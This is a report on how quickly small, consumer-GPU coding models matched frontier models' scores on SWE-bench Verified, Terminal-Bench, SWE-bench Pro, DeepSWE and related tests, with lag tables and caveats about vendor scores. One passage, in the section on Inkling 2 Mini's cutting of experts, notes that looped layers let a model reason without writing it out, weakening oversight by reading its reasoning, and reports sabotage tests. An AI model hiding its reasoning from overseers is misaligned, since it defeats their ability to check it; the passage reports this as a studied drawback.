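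Simple imitation worked as well. Nebius collected 32,161 successful runs by the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder and trained the general-purpose small model to reproduce them. This raised the small model's score to 50.3% with the 500-turn limit, level with Qwen's own small coding model. R2E-Gym and SWE-agent-LM-32B had relied on runs by Claude models, but later in 2025, runs by an open-weight model were enough to bring a small model up to the level of the October 2024 Claude.

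### gpt-oss-20b and its effort setting

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. The model has 20.9 billion parameters and uses 3.6 billion for each token. It is a general reasoning model rather than a coding specialist, and OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning methods similar to those it used for o3.

The user can set how long the model reasons by putting a keyword for low, medium or high effort in its instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, it scores 37.4% at low effort, almost 12 points below Claude, 53.2% at medium, and 60.7% at high, almost 12 points above Claude. Higher effort takes longer. OpenAI found that on most tests, accuracy grows roughly with the logarithm of the reasoning's length, so each equal gain requires multiplying the amount of text.

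It is debatable whether gpt-oss-20b on its high reasoning setting can be fairly compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In October 2024, Anthropic left OpenAI's o1 models out of its tables because they did so much computation before answering. By that standard, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B is a closer counterpart. But gpt-oss-20b submits one solution per task, and anyone willing to wait can use the high setting at home, so its score counts as a single-attempt match.

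The result is also the best supported of the summer. OpenAI again used 477 tasks, but if gpt-oss-20b had failed all 23 missing ones, it would still have scored 57.9% at high effort and 50.8% at medium. Even the reduced high-effort score is significantly above Claude's. Mavrin's independent test gave nearly the same score as OpenAI's.

### How long did it take?

The months in the table run from 22 October 2024.

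| Model | Release | Single attempt | Selected | Months after Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym 32B | April 2025 | 34.4% | 51.0% (26 runs) | about 6 |
| Devstral Small 1.0 (24B) | May 2025 | 46.8% | none | 7 |
| DeepSWE-Preview (32B) | 2 July 2025 | 42.2% | 59.0% (16 runs) | 8.3 |
| Devstral Small 1.1 (24B) | 10 July 2025 | 53.6% | none | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 31 July 2025 | 51.6% | none | 9.3 |
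| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 5 August 2025 | 60.7% | none | 9.4 |

The lag from 22 October 2024 to 10 July 2025 was 261 days, or 8.6 months. That is close to the nine months it took to match the June 2024 Claude, although the target score was almost 16 points higher. Counted from o3-mini's release, the lag was 5.3 months.

Requiring a statistically clear lead makes the date less than a month later, with gpt-oss-20b. If ties count, the first match is Devstral Small 1.0 in May. These two dates are only about two and a half months apart, so the treatment of noise makes little difference.

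Counting selected scores would shorten the lag further. R2E-Gym's 51.0% from April 2025 would cut it to about six months, but is a poor basis for a match because it is only ten tasks above Claude's score, and the small model had 26 attempts at each task while Claude had one. On a single attempt, the small model scored almost 15 points below this Claude, its teacher model. The first selected score clearly above 49.0% is DeepSWE-Preview's in July, which shortens the lag by only eight days.

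### Was gpt-oss-20b as good an agent as Claude?

OpenAI also tested gpt-oss-20b on Tau-Bench, in which a model acts as a customer service agent. The model talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records through software functions, and has to follow the company's rules. The benchmark has a retail part and a harder airline part. It requires some of the same skills as coding, such as using tools correctly over many steps. Anthropic had published Tau-Bench results for both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

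| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Tau-Bench Retail | Tau-Bench Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 53.2% | 47.3% | 42.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 60.7% | 54.8% | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 62.4% | 67.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 33.4% | 62.6% | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 49.0% | 69.2% | 46.0% |
| o3-mini | 49.3% | 57.6% | not listed |
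| o4-mini | 68.1% | 65.6% | not listed |
| o3 | 69.1% | 70.4% | not listed |

The match does not carry over to the retail test, where gpt-oss-20b at high effort is 14.4 points behind the October Claude, or to the airline test, where it is 8 points behind. In the retail test it also trails the June Claude, which it beats by 27 points on SWE-bench Verified.

Differences in testing could explain some of this gap. OpenAI (2025) explains in its launch notes for o3 and o4-mini that the simulated customers in the retail test sometimes make mistakes, and that this depends on which model plays the customer. Anthropic may have used a different model for that role. OpenAI also averaged five runs for o3 and o4-mini to reduce random variation, so the fall in gpt-oss-20b's airline score between medium and high effort may be noise.

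The comparison with o3-mini avoids most of these problems because OpenAI tested both models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b leads the older model by 11.4 points at fixing GitHub issues on SWE-bench Verified but trails it by 2.8 points in retail customer service.

OpenAI trained the larger gpt-oss-120b in much the same way as the small model, and the two are less than two points apart on SWE-bench Verified. The gap is 13 points on the retail tasks and about ten points (44.4% to 34.2%) on Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing in several programming languages. A small model thus seems to lose unusually little on SWE-bench Verified, at least in this family.

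gpt-oss-20b also looks less advanced on a broader measure than on coding. Epoch AI's *gpt-oss-20b* gives the model 135 on the group's general capability index, the same as a closed model OpenAI released nearly 11 months earlier, on 12 September 2024. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-20b was well ahead of o3-mini's headline score from only six months earlier.

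## Which frontier scores of 2025 have been matched since?

By early December 2026, small models had matched the SWE-bench Verified scores of five leading models of 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lags ranged from just under seven months to just under eleven. No small model has yet reached the 80.9% that Claude Opus 4.5 scored in November 2025. Inkling 2 Mini, which the American company Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, came closest with 79.2%, near enough to call a tie.

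### The scores to match

The frontier score rose by 18.6 points in nine months. Every figure in the table comes from the model's developer.

| Frontier model | Release | Score | Test setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 62.3% | Anthropic's scaffold with command, editing and planning tools |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extra computation | 24 February 2025 | 70.3% | Selected from several attempts, 489 tasks |
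| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 69.1% | OpenAI's own setup, 477 tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 72.7% | Anthropic's two-tool scaffold |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 74.9% | OpenAI's own setup, 477 tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 77.2% | Anthropic's two-tool scaffold, average of ten trials |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 80.9% | Anthropic's own setup |

Anthropic could not run 11 of the 500 tasks when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model solved 63.7% of the other 489 with a single attempt at each, or 62.3% of all 500 if the missing tasks count as failures. Choosing among several attempts raised the score on the same 489 tasks by 6.6 points, to 70.3%.

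OpenAI tested o3 and GPT-5 without the 23 tasks it usually omits. On the full set, o3 would score 65.9% if it failed all 23 and 70.5% if it solved them all. The same range for GPT-5 is 71.5% to 76.1%.

The small models follow in order of release.

| Consumer-GPU model | Release | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| CWM 32B | September 2025 | 53.9% (65.8% selected) |
| KAT-Dev-32B | September 2025 | 62.4% |
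| Devstral Small 2 (24B) | 9 December 2025 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | January 2026 | 59.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24 February 2026 | 72.4% (75.0% in April 2026) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16 April 2026 | 73.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22 April 2026 | 77.2% |
| Ornith-1.0-35B | June 2026 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 August 2026 | 77.8% (from a competitor) |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November 2026 | 79.2% |

### Half a task ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

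The Chinese video company Kuaishou released KAT-Dev-32B in late September 2025 and reported a score of 62.4%, or 312 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 62.3% is equivalent to 311.5 tasks. KAT-Dev-32B counts as the first match, seven months after Claude's release, but its half-task lead is not statistically significant. If Claude had solved all 11 missing tasks, it would have scored 64.5%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had already come within 1.6 points of Claude in August, close enough to call a tie, little more than five months after Claude's release.

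Meta released its Code World Model (CWM) in the same month. Its training data included records of Python programs as they ran, with the values of the variables after each step. The idea was that a model that can predict what code does should also write better code. CWM scored 53.9% on a single attempt and 65.8% when Meta ran it several times and selected a solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher in both settings, with 62.3% on a single attempt and a 4.5-point lead when both models used selection.

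Devstral Small 2 was the first to clearly lead Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in December, nine and a half months after Claude's release. Mistral AI's *Introducing: Devstral 2 and Mistral Vibe CLI* (2025) gives its score as 68.0%, which is 28.5 tasks more than Claude solved. That lead is statistically significant if fewer than about 211 tasks were solved by only one of the two models. The number would be about 228 if the two models' successes were independent, but models tend to fail on the same hard tasks, so it should be well below that.

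All three Devstral Small models have 24 billion parameters, but the score Mistral reported rose from 46.8% in May 2025 to 53.6% in July and 68.0% in December. Devstral Small 2, the December model, scored much lower on the public leaderboard, at 56.4%.

Newer small models did not always score higher. In January 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-4.7-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion parameters, and reported a score of 59.2%. That is almost nine points below Devstral Small 2 and slightly below gpt-oss-20b, which came out more than five months earlier.

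### The first model past o3

Devstral Small 2 also came within 1.1 points of o3, scoring 68.0% about eight months after OpenAI released o3. That score is near the middle of the range in which o3's score on all 500 tasks must fall, so the published figures give no reason to rank either model above the other.

Qwen3.5-27B was the first consumer-GPU model to pass o3, with a lag of 10.3 months. Alibaba's Qwen team released it on 24 February 2026, according to the team's project page, and reported a score of 72.4%, which is above the top of o3's possible range.

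Exactly a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release, Qwen3.5-27B also passed the 70.3% that Claude had reached with extra computation. Qwen's score came from a single attempt, while Claude's was selected from multiple attempts, so the difference in method favored Claude.

Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger Qwen model also released in February 2026, scored 70.6%. The table of matches excludes it because its 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, make it too big for a gaming card. Including it would shorten the lag behind o3 by about three weeks.

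On the project page, Qwen attributes part of the Qwen3.5 series' ability to reinforcement learning in "million-agent environments", with tasks that became more complex as training went on. DeepSWE-Preview, the best-known small model trained with reinforcement learning in 2025, learned from 512 attempts at a time. It's unclear how much of Qwen's training the 27-billion-parameter model received directly, because the description covers the whole series, up to a model with 397 billion parameters.

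### Why Qwen3.5-27B has two scores

Alibaba listed Qwen3.5-27B at 72.4% in February 2026 and at 75.0% in April, when it published results for the next generation. The 13-task difference affects the dates of two matches.

On the February figure, Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.3 points below Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.5 below GPT-5. On the April figure, it matched both, although it led GPT-5 by only half a task. Using the April figure shortens the lag behind Claude Sonnet 4 from 10.8 months to 9.1, and the lag behind GPT-5 from 8.5 months to 6.6.

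The whole difference could be due to chance, because 2.6 points is within the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found between repeated runs of one model.

The settings may also have changed. Alibaba Cloud describes the April setup as an internal scaffold with a command tool, a file-editing tool and a 200,000-token context window. Alibaba had good reason to rerun the older model in that setup, so that it could compare the two generations under the same conditions. If it did, 75.0% is the better figure for comparing Qwen models. The main dates here still use the scores from release.

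### Qwen3.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Alibaba released two small Qwen3.6 models within a week in April 2026, and between them they matched the next three frontier scores. The mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, came out first and scored 73.4%. That was 0.7 points above Claude Sonnet 4, released almost eleven months earlier, and within 1.5 points of GPT-5.

Six days later, the dense Qwen3.6-27B scored 77.2%, a clear lead of 4.5 points over Claude Sonnet 4. Its 2.3-point lead over GPT-5 counts as a tie because it is within three points, but Qwen3.6-27B would still be ahead if GPT-5 had solved all 23 tasks that OpenAI left out.

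Alibaba's model matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's score exactly, 6.7 months later. This is one of the fairer comparisons of its kind, because both developers tested on the full benchmark and used a scaffold with one tool for running commands and one for editing files. The main uncertainty is how many runs Alibaba's score is based on.

Qwen3.6 adds a setting that keeps the model's reasoning from all earlier turns, which Alibaba Cloud recommends for agents. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before each action, and chat software commonly drops the older parts to save room. In a long coding session with the setting on, an agent that has worked out at step 5 why a function fails doesn't have to do so again at step 30. Keeping the reasoning makes the context longer, which takes up more GPU memory.

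Alibaba emphasized the comparison with its own earlier flagship more than any with Claude. That flagship, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, was released in February and has nearly 15 times as many parameters as Qwen3.6-27B. It scored 76.2%, five tasks fewer than the smaller model, which is effectively a tie on this test. Alibaba had matched its data-center model with one for a gaming card in about two months.

Qwen models were the first to match each of the four frontier scores from o3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Alibaba measured the Qwen scores itself. For the April models, it used an internal scaffold that outsiders cannot easily rerun. If Qwen models score unusually well with that scaffold, four of the five matches would be affected.

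Ornith-1.0-35B, from June 2026, came too late to be the first to match a 2025 frontier score. Its score of 75.6% is 0.7 points above GPT-5's and 1.6 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5's. It makes the Qwen results somewhat easier to believe, since it is about the same size and scores about the same.

### A Qwen score from a competitor

The model card for Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released on 14 August 2026, gives no SWE-bench Verified score. The 77.8% in the table comes from Thinking Machines Lab, which published it in November to compare Inkling 2 Mini with its closest rival. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reproduces the comparison.

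Alibaba had little to gain from publishing the score. If the 77.8% figure is right, Qwen3.8-27B solved three more tasks than Qwen3.6-27B after almost four months of further work. Harder benchmarks leave more room to show an improvement.

Thinking Machines Lab's figure is useful evidence because the lab is a competitor with no interest in making Qwen look good. It presumably ran the test itself, since Alibaba's model card gave no score to copy. The result is close to what one would expect from Alibaba's own figures for Qwen3.6-27B, which mildly supports those figures too. It could also be a little low, since a competitor has less reason to look for the settings that suit the model best.

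The score of 77.8% changes none of the dates, because Qwen3.6-27B had already matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the score is 3.1 points below Claude Opus 4.5's, a gap slightly too large to count as a tie.

### How Inkling 2 Mini reuses its layers

Most language models pass each token through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Adding layers gives the model more steps of computation but takes up more memory, which is limited on a gaming card. Inkling 2 Mini sends each token through some of its layers more than once, which adds steps without adding weights.

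Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) calls this design a looped transformer. The model has 24 layers in four blocks of six, as Constantin (2026), in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim*, explains. The first and last blocks run once for each token, and the two middle blocks run three times. The number of layer steps is therefore

6 + 3 × 12 + 6 = 48,

twice the number of layers that the card has to store.

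Inkling 2 Mini is also a mixture-of-experts model, with 26.4 billion parameters in total and 3.4 billion active for each token. Botmonster Tech estimates that each repeat reads about 1 billion more weights, so the two extra passes raise the total from 3.4 billion to about 5.4 billion. This is why some descriptions give the model 3.4 billion active parameters and others 5.4 billion. The extra passes take time but almost no additional memory for weights, because the weights are already on the card.

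Thinking Machines Lab also trained a version without loops for comparison. According to Constantin, it cost 7.5% less to train but needed 140% more computation to run at the same level of performance. This is probably because a model without loops has to write out more of its reasoning, and each token requires another pass through the network.

The saving is relative to the same design without loops and may not hold against other models. In a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Inkling 2 Mini wrote about 38% more tokens per task than Qwen3.8-27B, although it needed much less computation per token.

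Loops help with reasoning but don't let a model store more facts. Thinking Machines Lab tested this with a research model that can run with different numbers of loops. More loops improved its results on tasks with long inputs, but not on tests of factual knowledge. Loops may still suit bug fixing, because the agent can look up most of what it needs in the project's files.

### Cutting two-thirds of the experts

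Inkling 2 Mini began training with 384 experts in each layer. Partway through, the lab cut this to 128, of which the model uses 8 for each token. Most of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters are in its experts, so the original model must have been well over twice the final size and too big for a gaming card.

Removing that much of a network damages it, so the lab repaired it through distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger one. According to Botmonster Tech, the pruned model trained on a trillion tokens with a larger Inkling model as its teacher, then went through reinforcement learning on another 2.2 trillion. The small coding models of spring 2025 also depended on a stronger model, but they learned from only a few thousand of its sessions. The teacher now belongs to the same company as the model it trains.

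The lab trained most of the weights in a 4-bit format from Nvidia, with the last four layers in 8 bits. The model takes up about 20 GB, so it fits on a 24 GB card with some room for context. The model's 79.2% score presumably comes from the same weights that people run at home, whereas most of the other scores come from uncompressed versions of the models.

Thinking Machines Lab discusses a safety drawback of the looped design. Loops let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out, which leaves less for people to check when they oversee the model by reading its reasoning. Without written reasoning, the research model could handle tasks that take a person 16 seconds when it used one pass, and 37 seconds when it used three. With more loops, its written reasoning grew shorter but stayed readable, and the model showed no greater tendency toward sabotage in agent tests.

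### Has any small model passed 80.9%?

No model in the table has matched Claude Opus 4.5's score. Inkling 2 Mini, released four days before the first anniversary of Opus 4.5, scored 1.7 percentage points lower, solving 396 of the 500 tasks against 404.5. That gap would be statistically significant only if the two models had different results on fewer than about 19 tasks. Two runs of the same model usually differ on more tasks than that, so on this evidence either model could be better at fixing these bugs.

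The setups may also differ. *Inkling 2 Mini & Looped Transformers* (Aleinikov, 2026) labels the 79.2% as a result from a scaffold with only a command line. If that is right, Inkling 2 Mini had fewer tools than Anthropic usually gives its models, and the comparison may be slightly unfair to it. However, the 79.2% is two weeks old and so far only a vendor score.

In the first independent test of ordinary coding work that Botmonster Tech found, Inkling 2 Mini read the code but finished without editing any file, so it ranked below Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had the same fault in 2024, before its agent training. One poor result in an unfamiliar scaffold doesn't refute Inkling 2 Mini's score on 500 tasks, but it is a reason to wait for an outside measurement before treating the model's tie with Claude Opus 4.5 as settled.

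Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 82.0% when Anthropic chose among parallel attempts, and no small model in the table has reached that score with selection.

### How long did each match take?

For each frontier score, the table shows how long small models took to reach it and how long they took to come within three points of it. The small models' scores are those their developers reported at release.

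| Frontier score | First match | Months | First tie or near miss | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 62.3% | KAT-Dev-32B, 62.4% | 7 | gpt-oss-20b, 60.7% | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, selected, 70.3% | Qwen3.5-27B, 72.4% | 12.0 | Devstral Small 2, 68.0% | 9.5 |
| o3, 69.1% | Qwen3.5-27B, 72.4% | 10.3 | Devstral Small 2, 68.0% | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, 72.7% | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 73.4% | 10.8 | Qwen3.5-27B, 72.4% | 9.1 |
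| GPT-5, 74.9% | Qwen3.6-27B, 77.2% | 8.5 | Qwen3.5-27B, 72.4% | 6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 77.2% | Qwen3.6-27B, 77.2% | 6.7 | same model | 6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9% | none | over 12 | Inkling 2 Mini, 79.2% | 11.9 |

If Qwen3.5-27B's later score of 75.0% is dated to the model's release, Qwen3.5-27B also tied with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in February 2026, 4.9 months after Sonnet 4.5 came out.

The lags grew longer up to Claude Sonnet 4, then shorter, because Qwen3.6-27B passed GPT-5 and matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same day. Much of the variation comes from when a few companies happened to release their models. For example, no small model in the table improved on Devstral Small 2 between December 2025 and late February 2026.

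Over the whole period, though, small models improved more slowly than the frontier had. The frontier rose from 62.3% to 80.9% in nine months. Small models took fifteen and a half months to make nearly the same gain, from 60.7% (gpt-oss-20b) to 79.2% (Inkling 2 Mini). Almost all of that gain came before May 2026, and scores rose only two points in the seven months after Qwen3.6-27B.

Small models may be running out of tasks they can solve, or developers may have lost interest in a test that no longer distinguishes their models. Qwen3.8-27B's model card doesn't report a score on the test, which fits the second explanation. Results on other coding tests could help decide between the two.

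### Where the closed models are now

Newer frontier models have surpassed Claude Opus 4.5, so a small model that ties with it matches the best models of a year ago. A tie with a current model can also be misleading. Inkling 2 Mini matched Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 on a cybersecurity benchmark, but Botmonster Tech points out that frontier models refuse many of the benchmark's tasks and get no credit for them.

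Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) makes a broader comparison, using the company's general index of model ability. Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8-27B both score 20, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna scores 28. Luna costs $0.15 per task, compared with $0.59 for Inkling 2 Mini through its developer's own service. Luna's low price makes it unlikely to be the most capable model OpenAI sells, so the gap to the frontier is probably greater than eight points.

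## Do the matches hold on other agentic benchmarks?

The matches hold on some benchmarks but not on others. Qwen3.6-27B tied with Claude Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, less than five months after Opus 4.5 came out. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers programming languages other than Python, small models still score well below Opus 4.5. They are much further behind on DeepSWE, a newer test with longer tasks, where the best small model scores 48.2% and the best frontier model scores 79.0%.

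Small models gained little on SWE-bench Verified after April 2026 but kept improving quickly on the other tests. SWE-bench Verified therefore probably has little room left to show progress.

### What the other tests involve

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | Finish a job from the command line, such as compiling old software or setting up a server |
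| SWE-bench Pro | 731 in the public set | Make larger changes to real projects, often across several files |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | Fix GitHub issues in nine languages, including Java, Go and Rust |
| DeepSWE | 113 | Complete long programming tasks that people wrote for the test |
| OSWorld-Verified | about 360 | Operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots |

All five benchmarks use automatic checks. Terminal-Bench inspects the state of the machine at the end, so any method that produces the right result passes. Like the coding tests, OSWorld-Verified requires a model to take many steps without losing track of the goal, though it doesn't test coding.

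DeepSWE is a benchmark from Datacurve, a company that builds training data for coding models. It is unrelated to DeepSWE-Preview, the 2025 model from Together AI. According to Epoch AI, the tasks are original and nobody has added a solution to the projects, so a model can't have seen the developers' fix. Each task has a hand-written program that checks what the code does rather than how it does it, which should prevent cases like the scikit-learn task whose hidden test required an exact warning text. The model works without internet access, and running out of time or context counts as a failure.

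The tasks come from 91 projects in five languages, typically one task per project. SWE-bench Pro has many more tasks, drawn from about forty projects, according to a talk summary by AI Engineer (2026). SWE-bench Verified takes nearly half of its issues from Django, so knowing one project well helps much more on that benchmark.

Some of these tests have several versions. By Alibaba's figures, Qwen3.6-27B scores 59.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 63.4% on the revised 2.1, so a score on one version is weak evidence of a match on the other. DeepSWE 1.1, from June 2026, kept the tasks but changed how they are run and graded, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*.

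### Qwen3.6-27B and Claude Opus 4.5

Alibaba published its comparison with Opus 4.5 when it released Qwen3.6-27B in April 2026. A copy of the model card, Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-27B-UD-MLX-6bit*, has these scores:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.3% | 59.3% | 0 |
| SWE-bench Pro, corrected by Alibaba | 53.5% | 57.1% | −3.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 71.3% | 77.5% | −6.2 |
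| NL2Repo (writing a whole project from a description) | 36.2% | 43.2% | −7.0 |
| SkillsBench | 48.2% | 45.3% | +2.9 |

The card has ten rows for coding agents. Qwen3.6-27B leads in three of them, ties in one and trails in six.

The Terminal-Bench tie came 149 days (4.9 months) after Opus 4.5's release on 24 November 2025, a shorter lag than any on SWE-bench Verified. No earlier model that fits on a gaming card seems to have matched Opus 4.5's score. In *Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2*, the next-best models of that size are Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with 51.5% and Google's Gemma4-31B with 42.9%.

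The tie is weak evidence that the two models are equally good, because the benchmark has only 89 tasks and the 95% interval around a score of 59.3% extends about ten points each way. Alibaba Cloud averaged five runs, which reduces random variation within each task but doesn't make up for the small number of tasks. Alibaba gave its model three hours per task on a machine with 32 processor cores and 48 GB of memory. It's unclear from the test notes whether Opus 4.5 ran under the same conditions or its score came from Anthropic.

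The SWE-bench Pro result is more informative because the test is larger and Alibaba ran all the models on the same corrected tasks. Opus 4.5 leads Qwen3.6-27B by 3.6 points there, close to its 3.7-point lead on SWE-bench Verified. The gap therefore stays about the same when the tasks require larger code changes.

It does somewhat worse relative to Opus 4.5 outside Python. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it trails by 6.2 points, or about 19 of the 300 tasks. That gap is statistically significant if fewer than about 90 tasks were solved by only one of the two models. Newer small models still score below Opus 4.5's 77.5%, which is now more than a year old. Thinking Machines Lab's launch table, which Botmonster Tech reproduces, lists 73.7% for Inkling 2 Mini and 70.0% for Qwen3.8-27B.

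### Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.6

Alibaba compared its next small model, Qwen3.8-27B, with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. The August model card by Qwen lists Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.4% | 73.0% | 78.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 53.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
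| NL2Repo | 36.2% | 42.3% | 47.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 63.9% | 84.3% | 72.7% |
| QwenSWEBench (Alibaba's own test) | 49.3% | 79.0% | 63.8% |

The SWE-bench Pro scores for Qwen3.8-27B and Opus 4.6 aren't comparable, so Qwen's lead of more than eight points doesn't show that it beat a six-month-old frontier model. Alibaba corrected faulty tasks in the benchmark and ran its own models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but used the officially reported score of 53.4% for Opus 4.6. Towards AI's newsletter *TAI #208* gave the same figure in June 2026, well before Alibaba's comparison.

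Alibaba's April results suggest that Opus 4.6's official score of 53.4% is too low for this comparison. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, scored 57.1% on the corrected tasks. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be worse at this kind of work, so most of the difference probably comes from the corrections and the test setup. Opus 4.6 would then score at least 57% under Alibaba's conditions.

An upper limit for Opus 4.6's score is harder to find. The card for Alibaba's largest model, also by Qwen, lists a score of 69.2% on corrected tasks for the later Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.6's score falls between those of the two related Claude models, Qwen3.8-27B's 61.7% could be above or below Opus 4.6's score.

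The scores support a match with Opus 4.5. Qwen3.8-27B beat its 57.1% by 4.6 points, 8.6 months after Opus 4.5 came out. Alibaba corrected the tasks for both models, but it used its own internal scaffold to test Opus 4.5 and Claude Code to test Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.6-27B has the same score, 53.5%, in both model cards, so the change of scaffold may not matter much. However, Alibaba may have carried that score over from the April card without retesting.

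One score suggests that Alibaba did carry some figures over. According to the August card, Alibaba ran every model except Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. But its score for Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter open model from Meta, is 51.2%, the same as in the comparison Hugging Face published with the model. That comparison gives Qwen3.6-27B 50.2%, which is 3.3 points lower than Alibaba's score for it.

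The OSWorld-Verified lead has a similar problem. Alibaba reports 63.9% for Qwen3.6-27B, while the Muse Glimmer comparison reports 75.6%. On the higher figure, Qwen3.6-27B had already passed Opus 4.6 in April, about two and a half months after Opus 4.6 came out. On Alibaba's figure, it was almost nine points short, and the match came with Qwen3.8-27B in August. The 11.7-point gap between the two figures is about the same as Qwen3.8-27B's lead over Opus 4.6. Oddly, the lower figure comes from the model's own developer. A low score for the old model makes the new one look like a bigger improvement, but a difference in setup could explain the gap just as well.

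QwenSWEBench deserves the least weight because nobody outside Alibaba can check it. Qwen3.8-27B scores 5.5 points higher on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI frontier model from the summer of 2026. On DeepSWE 1.1, however, Qwen3.8-27B scores almost 31 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol in Alibaba's own tables.

Opus 4.6 leads by a little over five points on each of the remaining two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and NL2Repo. On coding alone, Qwen3.8-27B was close to Opus 4.6 after six months but had probably not caught up in every area.

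### How DeepSWE separates models that look alike

Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B are 0.6 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, but on DeepSWE 1.1 Qwen3.6-27B scores 13.3% and Qwen3.8-27B scores 42.2%, or roughly 15 and 48 of the 113 tasks. Chance can't explain this difference, since its 95% interval would run from about 18 to 40 points even if the models had faced separate sets of tasks.

Size can't explain the gain either, because both models have 27 billion parameters in 64 layers of the same width. Qubrid AI's *Qwen3.8-27B Benchmarks* (2026) attributes the whole gain to later stages of training, mainly reinforcement learning and a form of distillation in which a model generates output and learns from a teacher model's feedback on it.

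Longer tasks can magnify a modest gain in reliability. Suppose a task has ten parts that succeed or fail independently, and all ten must work. A model that gets each part right 82% of the time finishes about 14% of such tasks. At 92%, it finishes about 43%. Real tasks aren't this tidy, but the example shows how a ten-point improvement on short pieces of work can triple a score on long ones. The same improvement would compound less on SWE-bench Verified, where most fixes are a few lines long.

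Poor compatibility with Claude Code, the scaffold Alibaba used for both models, is unlikely to be the main cause of the older model's lower score. Alibaba tried its largest models in two scaffolds and reported the better result, and the jump between generations was just as large, from 21.6% for Qwen3.7-Max to 56.6% for Qwen3.8-Max. Compatibility may still explain part of the difference, since Qwen lists better support for popular scaffolds among the improvements in Qwen3.8.

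Like DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench shows wider gaps between some models that score close together on SWE-bench Verified. In Alibaba's April figures, Qwen3.5-27B is 2.2 points behind Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified but 17.7 points behind on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Muse Glimmer scores 76.0% on SWE-bench Verified, about a point less than Qwen3.6-27B, and 51.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, almost 12 points less.

Current frontier models are far ahead of any small model on DeepSWE 1.1:

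| Model | DeepSWE 1.1 | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 79.0% | Meta |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% | Google DeepMind |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3% | Anthropic, average of five trials |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | Datacurve, four runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.0% | Alibaba's table |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.0% | Alibaba's table |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | Alibaba's table |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 56.6% | Alibaba |
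| **Inkling 2 Mini** | 48.2% | Thinking Machines Lab |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 42.2% | Alibaba |
| **Qwen3.6-27B** | 13.3% | Alibaba |

The three models in bold fit on a gaming card. The top four scores are within five points of each other, which is too close to rank them on 113 tasks, especially as their developers may have used different scaffolds. Datacurve runs every model on its leaderboard in mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold, while Alibaba's and Anthropic's figures come from other setups.

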